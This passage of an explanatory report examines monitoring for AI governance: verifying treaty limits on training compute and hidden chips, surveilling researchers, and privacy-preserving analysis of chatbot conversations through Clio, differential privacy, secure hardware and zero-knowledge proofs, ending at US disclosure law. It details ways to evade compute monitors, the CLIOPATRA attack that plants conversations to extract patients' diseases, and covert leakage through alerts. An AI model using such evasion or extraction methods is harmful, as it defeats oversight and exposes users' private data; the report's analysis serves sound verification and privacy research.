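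*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares these records with those of nuclear inspectors, who account for nuclear material and take environmental samples. But the same chips can do permitted work one hour and forbidden work the next, so a correct count of chips proves little by itself. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors make physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, while no comparable test shows in advance whether an AI model will cause harm. AI inspectors would have to measure computing power as a rough substitute for danger.

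### Checking a declared training run

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method called compute accounting. Under the draft treaty's rules, it would work roughly like this:

1. The company reports the run in advance, with all its code and training data and an estimate of the calculations needed. American and Chinese inspectors both have to approve it in writing.
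2. Inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leaves the building.
3. The operator logs what each chip does.
4. Inspectors repeat parts of the logged work in a separate data centre that both countries trust, and compare the results.
5. They subtract the confirmed work from the total time available on the chips. The data centre passes if too little time is left over for a forbidden run.

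The last step requires very accurate records. The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took. At the draft's assumed efficiency, a run of that size takes about 280,000 hours on one H100, the Nvidia chip that these proposals use as a standard unit. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could finish it in 28 hours. To rule out one forbidden run there over 90 days, inspectors would have to account for about 98.7% of the chips' time.

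A simpler method is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a slow connection to everything else. Such a group could run a model that answers users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not any code, so this may be the best option for protecting secrets. The limit would become less effective if developers learned to train models over slow connections.

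### What each method reveals and how soon it could work

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six approaches, which they call layers.

| Approach | What inspectors could learn | How close it is to use |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | Potentially everything the chips did | Technical problems remain, and countries may have to replace insecure chips |
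| Devices that intercept data between chips | Potentially code, data and parts of the model | Some versions could fit existing chips, and the strongest need new hardware |
| Power meters and similar sensors, plus repeated work | How busy the chips were, and the contents of any repeated work | Could fit existing chips, but technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programmes | Whatever staff choose to report | Nearly ready, with unknown effectiveness |
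| Interviews with staff | What people worked on and with whom | Nearly ready, with unknown effectiveness |
| National intelligence | Anything that spies, intercepted messages or hacking can obtain | Already in use, but hard for third parties to check |

Baker and colleagues think that each approach could eventually be enough to verify compliance on its own, although a determined state could probably get around the technical ones today. Their proposals deliberately cover only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so smaller users would not be monitored. They also want safeguards against theft of secrets and abuse of power, such as requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

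Scher and Thiergart expect most of the technical methods to take years of research, with physical inspections used in the meantime. They are more hopeful about a secure processor that would sit beside each chip and record its activity. They think engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. These are estimates by researchers who work on verification, and no government has tested a complete system.

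### What a power meter misses

Power readings look attractive because they reveal relatively little and do not depend on the operator's own software. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much computation a dishonest operator could hide even if the power meter were perfectly accurate.

The energy needed for a calculation varies. On an Nvidia A100 chip, it depended mainly on the number format and partly on the numbers themselves, since multiplying zeros takes less energy. Even when inspectors know the format, one calculation may take from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). An operator can do the declared work at 1.10 picojoules per calculation while inspectors have to allow for 2.19. Hidden calculations can take as little as 0.51 picojoules, so the operator can use the difference to run about two of them for each declared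 one.

The time left on the chip also limits what an operator can hide. In the worst case, inspectors could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a less precise format that runs twice as fast. The worst case assumes that every condition favours the cheat at once, which may be impossible in practice. When the researchers staged a deception, however, they hid work equal to 41% of capacity.

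The worst case falls to 34% if inspectors repeat the declared work on their own chips and know how fast the operator's chips are running. Inspectors have no ready method for measuring that speed, and without knowing it, the worst case stays near 100%. The figure falls to 7.1% if the hidden work must also resemble two realistic AI workloads that the researchers measured, and to 5.9% if inspectors can also assume that the chip never sits cold and idle.

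Even 5.9% would be too high for the draft treaty. If that figure held for 10,000 H100s over 90 days, the hidden work could total about four and a half times the treaty's limit for a single training run. The study measured individual A100s using their built-in energy counters, so the figure for a whole data centre could be higher or lower. For now, a power meter could support other checks but not replace them.

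### Chips that nobody declared

All these checks require inspectors to know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and concluded that finding hidden chips is the first task to become infeasible as the permitted amount of computing falls. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15%. It looked only for large sites and used public sources, so intelligence agencies should do better.

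The draft treaty would require any group of more than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be in a declared facility. Its drafters expect this rule to be hard to enforce.

| Hidden H100s | Difficulty of finding them, according to the treaty's authors | Time to reach the limit for a training run |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | Close to the point where it may become quite difficult | 4 months |
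| 16 | Likely to be challenging | 2 years |

Someone with a hundred hidden chips could therefore exceed the limit within four months. One such violation would probably not be catastrophic, because the authors set the limit below the level they expect to be dangerous with 2025 methods. The danger would grow as researchers found ways to get more from each chip.

### Whom the treaty would watch

The computing power AI needs to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. After three more years at that rate, work that now needs 16 chips would need less than one. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. To avoid this, they propose restricting the research behind these improvements, which is one reason to monitor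 researchers.

The draft treaty covers research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Its technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Countries could not fund, publish or teach the banned research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

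To enforce this, American and Chinese officials could interview people who once worked on restricted topics or now work in related areas. The technical body could also track where these people work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The draft lets countries decide which areas count as related, so the number of people covered is not fixed, but its authors estimate the size of several groups. The last column of the table below assumes that monitoring wrongly flags 1% of innocent people.

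| Group | Estimated size | People wrongly suspected |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Probably hundreds | A few |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 | 50 |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | 700 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | 10,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | 100,000 for every 10 million |

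If ten people were working on a secret project and investigators detected nine of them, the investigators would wrongly suspect about five people for each one they correctly suspected in the group of 5,000, and about 78 in the group of 70,000. The size of the smallest group is the least certain. The estimate is based partly on a statement by the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model.

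*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a later paper by one of the people who wrote the treaty, goes further than the treaty. It lists 28 possible measures, including monitoring software on researchers' work devices, offices where personal devices are forbidden, lie detectors and sting operations. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence work the most promising ways to find secret projects. For declared organisations he prefers automated checks, such as software that reviews code and reports only violations. One of these checks would scan every prompt and answer on monitored chips for signs of banned research, which would extend the monitoring from a few thousand researchers to everyone who uses a chatbot running on those chips.

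Scher also guesses that making the research illegal would by itself cut worldwide effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If so, surveillance would prevent little research beyond what the ban already prevents. The main exception is a government's own secret project, because a government can tell its scientists to ignore the ban.

### The case for the treaty and the objections to it

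Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these burdens, since governments already impose strict rules on nuclear power for much smaller risks. They accept that officials could abuse the treaty's powers, but they think an unrestricted race carries a greater risk of tyranny because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

It is right to compare the treaty with what would happen without it, but experts disagree about how large the danger is. In a 2023 survey that the paper cites, 38% of the researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms people at every task, so most gave a lower chance. Even a large danger does not prove that any particular measure would reduce it.

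A ban on teaching and publishing would severely restrict academic freedom. It would also be hard to follow, because nobody has yet defined the banned research precisely. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the definition immediately, for up to 30 days without the approval of the treaty's Executive Council, so a legal project could suddenly become illegal. Some precedents are not reassuring. American law treats nuclear-weapons information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, and the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. Until 1996, the United States also used arms-export rules to restrict encryption, which now protects ordinary people's messages and bank accounts.

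Governments could also use the monitoring system against their own scientists. Scher warns of political repression and surveillance overreach. The draft agreement lets a researcher's home country supervise interviews to prevent misconduct. This can help protect researchers from foreign interviewers, but it makes matters worse for those who fear their own government.

The draft contains some useful safeguards. Inspectors could not take data out of a training facility, and a log would record their access to it. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum, and no confidentiality agreement could stop them from reporting a violation. But the article on monitoring researchers gives them no right of appeal and sets no date for deleting records or for ending the monitoring of someone who has left the field.

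To check for secret state AI projects, a country could be asked to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But each inspection would need the unanimous approval of the Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse such inspections, although nobody has ever requested one. A veto would look suspicious, but inspectors still wouldn't learn what was at the site.

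The chance of finding a secret project also depends on the number of visits. If intelligence agencies identified 200 equally suspicious buildings and one contained the project, 20 visits in a year would give a 10% chance of finding it. Narrowing the list to 40 buildings would raise the chance to 50%.

Whistleblowers may be more useful than extra visits, and they intrude much less on privacy. If each member of a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that somebody reports it that year is 87% with 200 staff and 18% with 20. Projects will need fewer people as AI systems do more of the research, so both whistleblowing and the surveillance of researchers will probably become less effective. Scher notes that AI systems are easy to copy and harder to find than human researchers, although fewer people would object to monitoring them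 closely.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, and the United States asked for seven. According to Daley, each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept rather than a technical calculation. Every visit would also have been a chance to spy. The two sides disagreed about other matters as well, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

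Daley expects the same conflict over AI, and thinks better technology could make it worse. Suppose China gave inspectors the hourly power readings of a data centre. Better software could help them find smaller violations, but it might also reveal how often a laboratory runs large experiments, how reliable its chips are and how quickly the country could mobilise computing power in a crisis. Analysts could combine the readings with satellite images and job advertisements, or study them again years later with more capable AI.

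China would foresee this and might offer only daily readings. The United States would then be less sure that China was complying, and might ask for site visits, which would reveal even more. Opponents of the agreement in Washington could also present every remaining doubt as proof that cheating was possible. In the nuclear talks, opponents pointed out that a bomb exploded in a large underground cavity sends out a weaker signal. They were right, but it was uncertain whether anyone could set off such an explosion without leaving other evidence. A more powerful monitor can therefore leave fewer terms that both sides would accept.

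To slow this cycle, Daley wants monitoring to show whether a country is complying without revealing anything else, a property he calls "filterability". The inspected country should also be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. A 1987 nuclear treaty came close to this at some missile factories. Inspectors at the gate could weigh and sometimes X-ray departing vehicles large enough to hold a banned missile, but they could not enter the factories. For AI, a device might report once a month only whether an undeclared training run had taken place, perhaps using zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Daley admits that nobody knows whether this could withstand a determined state. It would also not limit what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

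The draft treaty takes nearly the opposite approach. Its technical body would have to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. This would reassure each country that nobody is hiding evidence from it, but it would also give each a detailed picture of the other's AI industry. One compromise would be to keep the raw records locked at the site, send both governments only the findings, and open the records under agreed rules if a finding is disputed.

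The two sides can avoid the cycle that Daley describes if they agree in advance on what the monitor may report. Better software helps spies only if they have data to run it on. Under such a limit, the two sides can use any improvement in the software to reach the same confidence with fewer readings. Daley also recommends that they test the equipment together before negotiating, to find out what it detects and what it leaks. Scientists spent two decades on such tests before the nuclear test-ban treaty of the 1990s, and AI negotiators are unlikely to have that long.

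### When this much monitoring would be worth its cost

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development agreed between a leading country and a follower. In the model, the pause can last only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In the main example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so by month 24 a secret project would need only 5.7 months. The less time each country has to respond, the more closely it must watch the other, and after about 19 months the monitoring is no longer worth its cost. Halving that cost extends the pause to nearly 32 months, while doubling it makes the pause unworkable from the start.

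Gan's payoffs are assumptions, and he counts only the resources spent on monitoring. If the secrets lost through monitoring were worth as much as those resources, the total loss would double, and in his example no agreement would be possible. Daley's separability requirement therefore affects whether an agreement is possible, as well as how much privacy it protects.

The model also suggests that an AI agreement needs frequent review. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the 1991 START nuclear treaty as perhaps the closest precedent. START was meant to last 15 years, many times longer than the pause in Gan's example. The draft treaty allows a cap on chip production, which would slow the growth in computing power that shortens the pause.

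Four conditions would have to hold for monitoring on this scale to pass the cost-benefit test:

- Both governments fear a catastrophe, or a surprise by the other side, more than they value a secret lead. If the leader expects to gain lasting dominance by finishing first, it has little reason to join.
- Inspectors can account for so many chips that those still hidden could not support a dangerous project.
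- Warnings arrive before anyone can finish and copy a forbidden model.
- The monitoring answers the question of compliance without exposing much else.

The second and fourth conditions do not hold today, and the first does not seem to either, so the full treaty would probably fail the test if governments adopted it now. Daley's milder deal could pass the test sooner. It requires declarations and chip counts at large data centres, but no monitoring of individual researchers.

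Monitoring researchers should be justified separately from monitoring chips. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that a secret project causes $100 trillion of harm, and that a warning would let people avert half of it. If monitoring researchers detected an extra 5% of such projects, beyond those that chip checks and whistleblowers would find, it would be worth $2.5 billion a year. That is $500,000 per person if 5,000 people are monitored, about $36,000 if 70,000 are, and $250 if 10 million are.

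All these inputs are guesses, and a yearly chance ten times lower would make every figure ten times smaller. But whatever the stakes, the value per person falls steeply as the group grows. Interviews and employment checks for a few thousand people could be justified if they could appeal to an independent body and the monitoring ended a fixed time after they left the field. Extending the same monitoring to everyone who attends an AI conference would be much harder to justify.

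## Techniques that report findings without exposing the records

Daley's ideal monitor would show whether a country is complying with an agreement and reveal nothing else. AI companies could use something similar for their users. Much of the privacy harm from monitoring comes from strangers reading private messages, so software that passed on only the findings would reduce that harm while D, the extra detection, stayed the same. Existing techniques come fairly close to this when a company wants to know how people in general use its chatbot, but they help much less with finding one dangerous person.

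### How Clio works

Anthropic uses a tool called Clio, which it renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026, to study conversations with Claude without having staff read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe these steps:

1. **Extract attributes.** An AI model reads each conversation and answers set questions, such as what the user wanted. Ordinary software records simpler facts, such as the number of messages.
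2. **Remove identifying details.** The model has instructions to leave names, addresses and other private information out of its answers.
3. **Group similar conversations.** Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and puts answers with similar numbers together.
4. **Drop small groups.** The software discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
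5. **Summarise.** A model reads a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and a short description, again without private information.
6. **Check.** A model grades each description for privacy, and the software deletes those that fail.

Suppose 400 people ask Claude to help with a letter to their landlord about mould. An analyst might see a group called "Draft complaints about housing conditions" and the number 400, but none of the letters.

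The tool costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations. In a test on 19,476 made-up conversations, it put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

### What Anthropic has found with it

Clio is most useful against abuse that involves many accounts. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke Anthropic's rules, but together they revealed an automated spam operation. Anthropic also found accounts that used an identical, elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and others that resold access to Claude. Anthropic banned all of these accounts.

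Anthropic also used Clio to look for mistakes in its other monitors. Its safety classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, programmers with questions about security, and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. Correcting these false flags also helps privacy. The classifiers had missed many translations of sexually explicit text as well.

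For safety investigations, however, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace a group back to individual accounts. If a group looks suspicious, designated staff read flagged conversations. Anthropic's assurance to users that Clio never analyses a specific individual's behaviour applies only when Clio is used to study general patterns. Anthropic needs to identify accounts in safety investigations because it can't ban a spam network without knowing which accounts belong to it. Clio can still reduce the number of conversations that people read by directing them to suspicious groups.

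Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. It would probably group one user's planning of a real attack with a much larger number of conversations about violent fiction, where it would be hard to notice.

Mistakes are also harder to notice when nobody reads the conversations. In spring 2026, Anthropic let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR design studies of about 250,000 Claude conversations each, and gave them only the grouped results. The researchers first tested their questions on a public collection of chats, where they could check the answers. Anthropic found that some questions that had worked on the public chats produced misleading categories on the Claude conversations.

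A question that assumes a problem exists can produce misleading findings. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude to criticise every conversation, it will find a fault in each one, however small. A regulator who saw only the summaries could then conclude that misconduct was widespread.

### Whether the summaries leak

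Accidental leaks seem fairly easy to prevent. Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other unique strings in 3,000 synthetic conversations. When the summaries quoted examples, they leaked planted strings from 50 of the 52 conversation groups that contained any. None appeared once Mehta required at least 25 conversations per group and deleted anything that looked like an identifier. But the deletion rules included patterns that matched the planted strings, so this result is not very surprising. The minimum group size also removed 41% of the groups.

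Deliberate attacks are harder to stop. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran their own copy of Clio and tried to learn from its summaries which disease a patient had. They made up 100 medical chats and mixed each with about 1,000 real chats from a public collection. The attacker knew the patient's age, sex and one symptom, and could plant conversations in the data and read the final summaries.

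When Clio ran on Alibaba's Qwen models, the attacker named a disease for 65% of the patients, and about 98% of those answers were correct. An AI model that saw only the patients' known details guessed the disease correctly for 22% of them. The attack was much less successful when Clio ran on Claude or analysed more conversations.

| Models running Clio | Conversations analysed | Symptoms known to the attacker | Patients whose disease the attacker named |
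|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1,000 | 1 | 65% |
| Claude | 1,000 | 1 | 17% |
| Claude | 1,000 | 5 | 26% |
| Claude | 10,000 | 5 | 8% |
| Claude | 100,000 | 5 | 2% |

Anthropic runs Clio on Claude models and often analyses hundreds of thousands of conversations, so 2% is probably closer to the real risk than 65%. Even at 2%, the failure would be serious for the people affected, because the attacker chooses the target and can be almost certain of the answer.

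Clio's final privacy check, which the researchers had left out of the main tests, did not catch these leaks. When they ran it on 163 summaries from which the attacker had extracted a disease, it passed all of them and gave more than half of them the top grade, often because they contained no names and each detail seemed common. But a few common details together can identify a person to somebody who already knows most of them.

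### The dispute over Anthropic's audit

The researchers reported the weakness to Anthropic. The company acknowledged the overall risk, commented on how feasible such an attack would be, and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access to Clio.

In August 2026, Anthropic published the grouped results of its pilot with outside researchers and the findings of a privacy audit. For the audit, Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify people from the results. They could not identify any users, but they linked one group to a popular open-source program because the group's description repeated some of the program's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially in future studies.

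The audit assumed an attacker who works only from published results. Anthropic had considered attackers who plant conversations and judged the method possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. Anthropic announces a study's dates only afterwards, so the attacker would not know when to act. The planted conversations would also have to be selected in random sampling, form a large enough group and pass both automated and human review.

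Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit does not rule out their attack. Outside researchers now take part in these studies, and they or people they know could learn the design in advance. Clio's privacy would then depend on how hard it is to insert a very large number of conversations, and malicious users reportedly do that already.

The audit is good evidence that people can't easily identify users by studying the summaries, but it did not test planted conversations. Random sampling is probably Anthropic's best defence against those. Suppose Claude's users had 250 million conversations during a study that sampled 250,000. To get 50 conversations into the sample, an attacker would have to plant about 50,000, and the target's own conversation would still have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sampled. A company that used such a tool to monitor every conversation would lose this protection,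 although fewer outsiders would see the results.

### Differential privacy

Clio's protections depend largely on AI models following their instructions. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one record, whatever the models do. A procedure M satisfies it if, for any two sets of records x and x′ that differ by one record, and for any set E of possible results:

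*Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ*

ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values give stronger protection. The number e is about 2.718, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails.

Suppose δ is zero and a report has a 10% chance of appearing without one user's conversation in the data. Adding the conversation can raise that chance to at most about 11% if ε is 0.1, or 27% if ε is 1. If ε is 5, the formula multiplies 10% by about 148, which exceeds 100%, so it sets no useful limit on the chance of that report appearing.

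A company can usually meet the limit by adding random noise to its totals. If 1,000 conversations mention planned violence and the company adds noise suited to an ε of 1, the published figure will be between 997 and 1,003 about 97% of the time. The total stays useful, but nobody can be sure from it whether a particular conversation was included.

### What Urania guarantees and what it loses

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Google that does much the same job as Clio, but with differential privacy. The system adds noise when it groups conversations and when it counts the conversations in each group. An AI model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes a description of each group from the most common keywords alone. This last model never receives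 the conversations, so it can't repeat a secret from them even if it ignores its instructions.

Each of these steps uses up some of the total ε, as does choosing the list of keywords from private conversations. The researchers compared Urania's summaries with those of a simplified Clio to see how many topics remained.

| Total ε | Share of topics covered |
|---|---|
| No limit | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
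| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of groups also fell from about 3,700 at the weakest protection to 300 at the strongest. AI judges preferred Urania's summaries in 62% to 70% of comparisons but gave both systems very low marks for how well the summaries described individual conversations.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because even an ε of 5 allows one conversation to make a report about 148 times as likely. At that level, Urania also lost more than nine tenths of the topics. In practice, Urania may protect people better than this worst case suggests. When Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on a version of Urania with an ε of 25, 15% to 51% of the attacker's answers were right, depending on the model, compared with 100% against Clio. At an ε of 50, the range was 58% to 100%. Kairouz worked on both papers, so this was not a fully independent test.

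The guarantee also covers a single conversation rather than everything a user writes, so for someone with 20 conversations in the data, the effective ε could be 20 times as large. The guarantee applies only to what the company publishes and does not stop an employee or a thief from reading the original records.

These limits matter less for broad questions about very large groups. A later Google paper on image generation, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), describes *Urania*'s method as a way to learn about patterns of use without exposing individuals.

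### Why it cannot single out a dangerous user

Suppose a company tries to use differential privacy to find one dangerous person among a million users, each with one conversation. For every user, it publishes the number of conversations about a planned attack, which is either 0 or 1, plus the noise required for an ε of 1. The published figure will be 1 or more about 73% of the time for the dangerous user and about 27% of the time for a harmless one, so about 270,000 harmless users would look suspicious.

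A better monitor would not solve this, because the noise limits how much anyone can learn about each user even if the monitor reads every conversation perfectly. In this example, a published figure can multiply the odds that a particular user is dangerous by at most 2.7. If the odds were one in a million beforehand, they are at most 2.7 in a million afterwards, which is far too low to justify a police visit.

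If the company raised ε to 10, only about 45 harmless users would look suspicious. But the figures would also show almost exactly who had written about an attack, which differential privacy is supposed to hide.

Frequent reports cause a similar problem because their ε values add up. Thirty daily reports with an ε of 1 each have a total ε of 30 if they cover the same records. A company can keep the total low by giving each report a smaller ε, but each report would then need much more noise.

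### Secure hardware

Software can only find an individual by examining records that can be linked to that person, but secure hardware can limit who sees those records. Some processors can seal off part of a computer's memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a digital fingerprint of the software running there, which outsiders can check before they send any data. This process is called remote attestation. Monitoring software could then read conversations inside the sealed area and send out only an alert.

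OpenAI is developing a service for business customers, Private Safety Processing, that would also show its staff only alerts. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the software looks for attacks spread over many requests, the kind that led Anthropic to require storage. The content stays on the customer's systems or in storage that only the customer can unlock. OpenAI's staff see the type and severity of each alert, and the customer decides whether to show them the text. The existing exception for suspected child abuse images still applies.

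Private Safety Processing could give businesses much of the benefit of stored records without the exposure, but it makes alerts harder to check. OpenAI's reviewers could read the text only with the customer's consent, and a customer planning an attack would have good reason to refuse. The service also does not cover ordinary ChatGPT accounts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, so it would not change how OpenAI reviews those users before reporting them to the police.

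Users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever has checked the software, according to *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026). The paper's design also does not cover attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates as other open problems. An update, for example, changes the program's fingerprint, so somebody has to check the new version.

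Even short alerts can reveal a lot if there are enough of them. Shiina and colleagues point out that OpenAI's design limits what each review discloses but leaves open how much a series of reviews can disclose in total. An alert with 16 possible values can carry 4 bits of information, so a malicious program could leak about 500 characters of text through 1,000 alerts.

Shiina and colleagues propose that nothing derived from a user's messages should leave the sealed area until the system has recorded it in a log. Each entry would give the exact contents, the recipient and the reason. The user could read the log, and the company could not secretly alter it. On 723 test tasks, the system took only 0.44% longer with the log. With so little delay, the log seems a practical way to discourage a company from collecting more than it admits. But a suspect who read the log would learn that the company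 had reported them, so a police referral might need an entry that stays hidden for a fixed period.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A company may also want to show a regulator that it followed a rule without handing over its records. It could use a zero-knowledge proof, which Daley suggested for checking treaties.

In a simple example of such a proof, Anna wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. The friend hides the balls, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks Anna whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, Anna could only guess, and her chance of giving 20 correct answers in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the friend can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

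Cryptographers have built proofs of this kind for calculations by AI models, including large language models. An AI company could publish a digital fingerprint of its monitor and of a set of transcripts. It could then prove to the regulator, without showing any transcripts, that the monitor had read the whole set and flagged exactly 12. But the proof would cover only the transcripts in the set, so it would not reveal whether the company had failed to log some of its agents, as happened with the deleted jobs at Anthropic.

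People often have to judge whether a flagged transcript is really dangerous, and their judgement is harder to put into a zero-knowledge proof. In October, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that no method can verify in zero knowledge every claim that depends on an outside source of answers, such as a doctor's opinion or a laboratory test.

One example is a company that says its AI has designed a molecule that passes certain laboratory tests, and wants to keep the molecule secret. A business partner can't rely on the company's word, because a dishonest company with a useless molecule could invent good results and send the same messages as an honest one. The partner can't tell the two apart without asking the laboratory to test the molecule, and to do that it would have to know what the molecule is.

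The result holds even if the partner can spend far more time checking than the original calculation took, and even under a weaker privacy standard that lets the partner learn part of the secret but not all of it. Having two AI systems debate the claim in front of a judge does not help either. If both know the secret, either could reveal it, and if only one does, the same problem arises.

The proof assumes that the outside source's answers behave like independent random numbers. Real laboratory results and human judgements have patterns, which a method designed for one particular task might be able to use. The result therefore rules out a universal method but not zero-knowledge checks of many individual claims.

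Chiesa and colleagues also found a way around the problem, which is to have the outside source digitally sign each answer. The company can then prove that it holds genuine answers supporting its claim without revealing the questions or the answers. The method relies only on a standard cryptographic assumption about hash functions, which produce digital fingerprints. For AI monitoring, an outside assessor could read each flagged transcript and sign a verdict. The company could then prove to a regulator that every flag had a signed verdict and that it had acted on every serious one. The regulator would not see the transcripts, but the assessor would, and the regulator would have to trust the assessor to sign honest verdicts. States that monitor each other's chips could use signed sensor readings in the same way.

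### What each task still has to reveal

| Task | Most suitable technique | What somebody must still see | What the technique cannot ensure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring trends | Grouped summaries, with differential privacy if outsiders will see them | Approximate totals and broad topics | That the company keeps the original records safe |
| Finding an individual | Automated scanning inside secure hardware | The person's account, and enough of the conversation for a reviewer to judge it | That the alert is correct |
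| Proving compliance | Zero-knowledge proofs, with signed verdicts where people have to judge | The rule and the result, and for signed verdicts the records themselves, which the signer reads | That the set of records is complete |

When the goal is to find an individual, the most useful improvement would be to reduce the number of conversations that people read. In the earlier chatbot example, about 900,000 flags reached human reviewers. If a second automated check inside secure hardware were as accurate as those reviewers, it would pass on only about 9,700 conversations, and the other 890,000 people's messages would stay unread. Nobody has yet shown that software can do this reliably. A company could test it on cases its staff have already reviewed, without exposing any more conversations.

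## Legal limits on collecting, keeping and using the records

Tools such as Clio protect users only while the company keeps their protections switched on, but legal limits apply even when a company or government finds them inconvenient. American constitutional law mainly limits what the government can do with people's conversations and leaves companies fairly free to read what their own users write, while European law limits both governments and companies.

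### When a company may give conversations to the police

The main American statute, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, forbids companies that offer communication or storage services to the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of users' communications, unless an exception applies. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the Act covers chatbots. For more than 20 years, courts have treated data that passes between a person and a website as an electronic communication, even though no human is at the other end. On this view, both a prompt and the chatbot's answer count as contents.

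According to the text on FindLaw, a company may disclose contents with the user's consent, or when necessary to protect its rights or property. It may also disclose them to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving "danger of death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure without delay. Like Canadian law at the time of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, this emergency exception permits a warning but does not require one.

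This wording affects the proposal to drop "imminent" from OpenAI's threshold for calling the police. The Act requires the disclosure to be urgent but does not specify how soon the attack must be. A company could argue that disclosing a credible threat is urgent even if the attack may be months away, because the police need time to act. If a court disagreed, the company would have to rely on another exception, such as consent. Companies usually seek consent through their privacy policies, but *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) notes that critics often question whether this is legally sufficient.

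The Act also provides a little of the missing evidence on how often such warnings prove right. Every year the attorney general must tell Congress how many accounts the Justice Department received emergency disclosures about, and summarise the basis for disclosure in cases the department closed without charges. These reports don't cover warnings sent directly to local police, so Congress would have to extend the requirement before anyone could use the reports to judge AI companies' referrals as a whole.

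### Whether the police need a warrant

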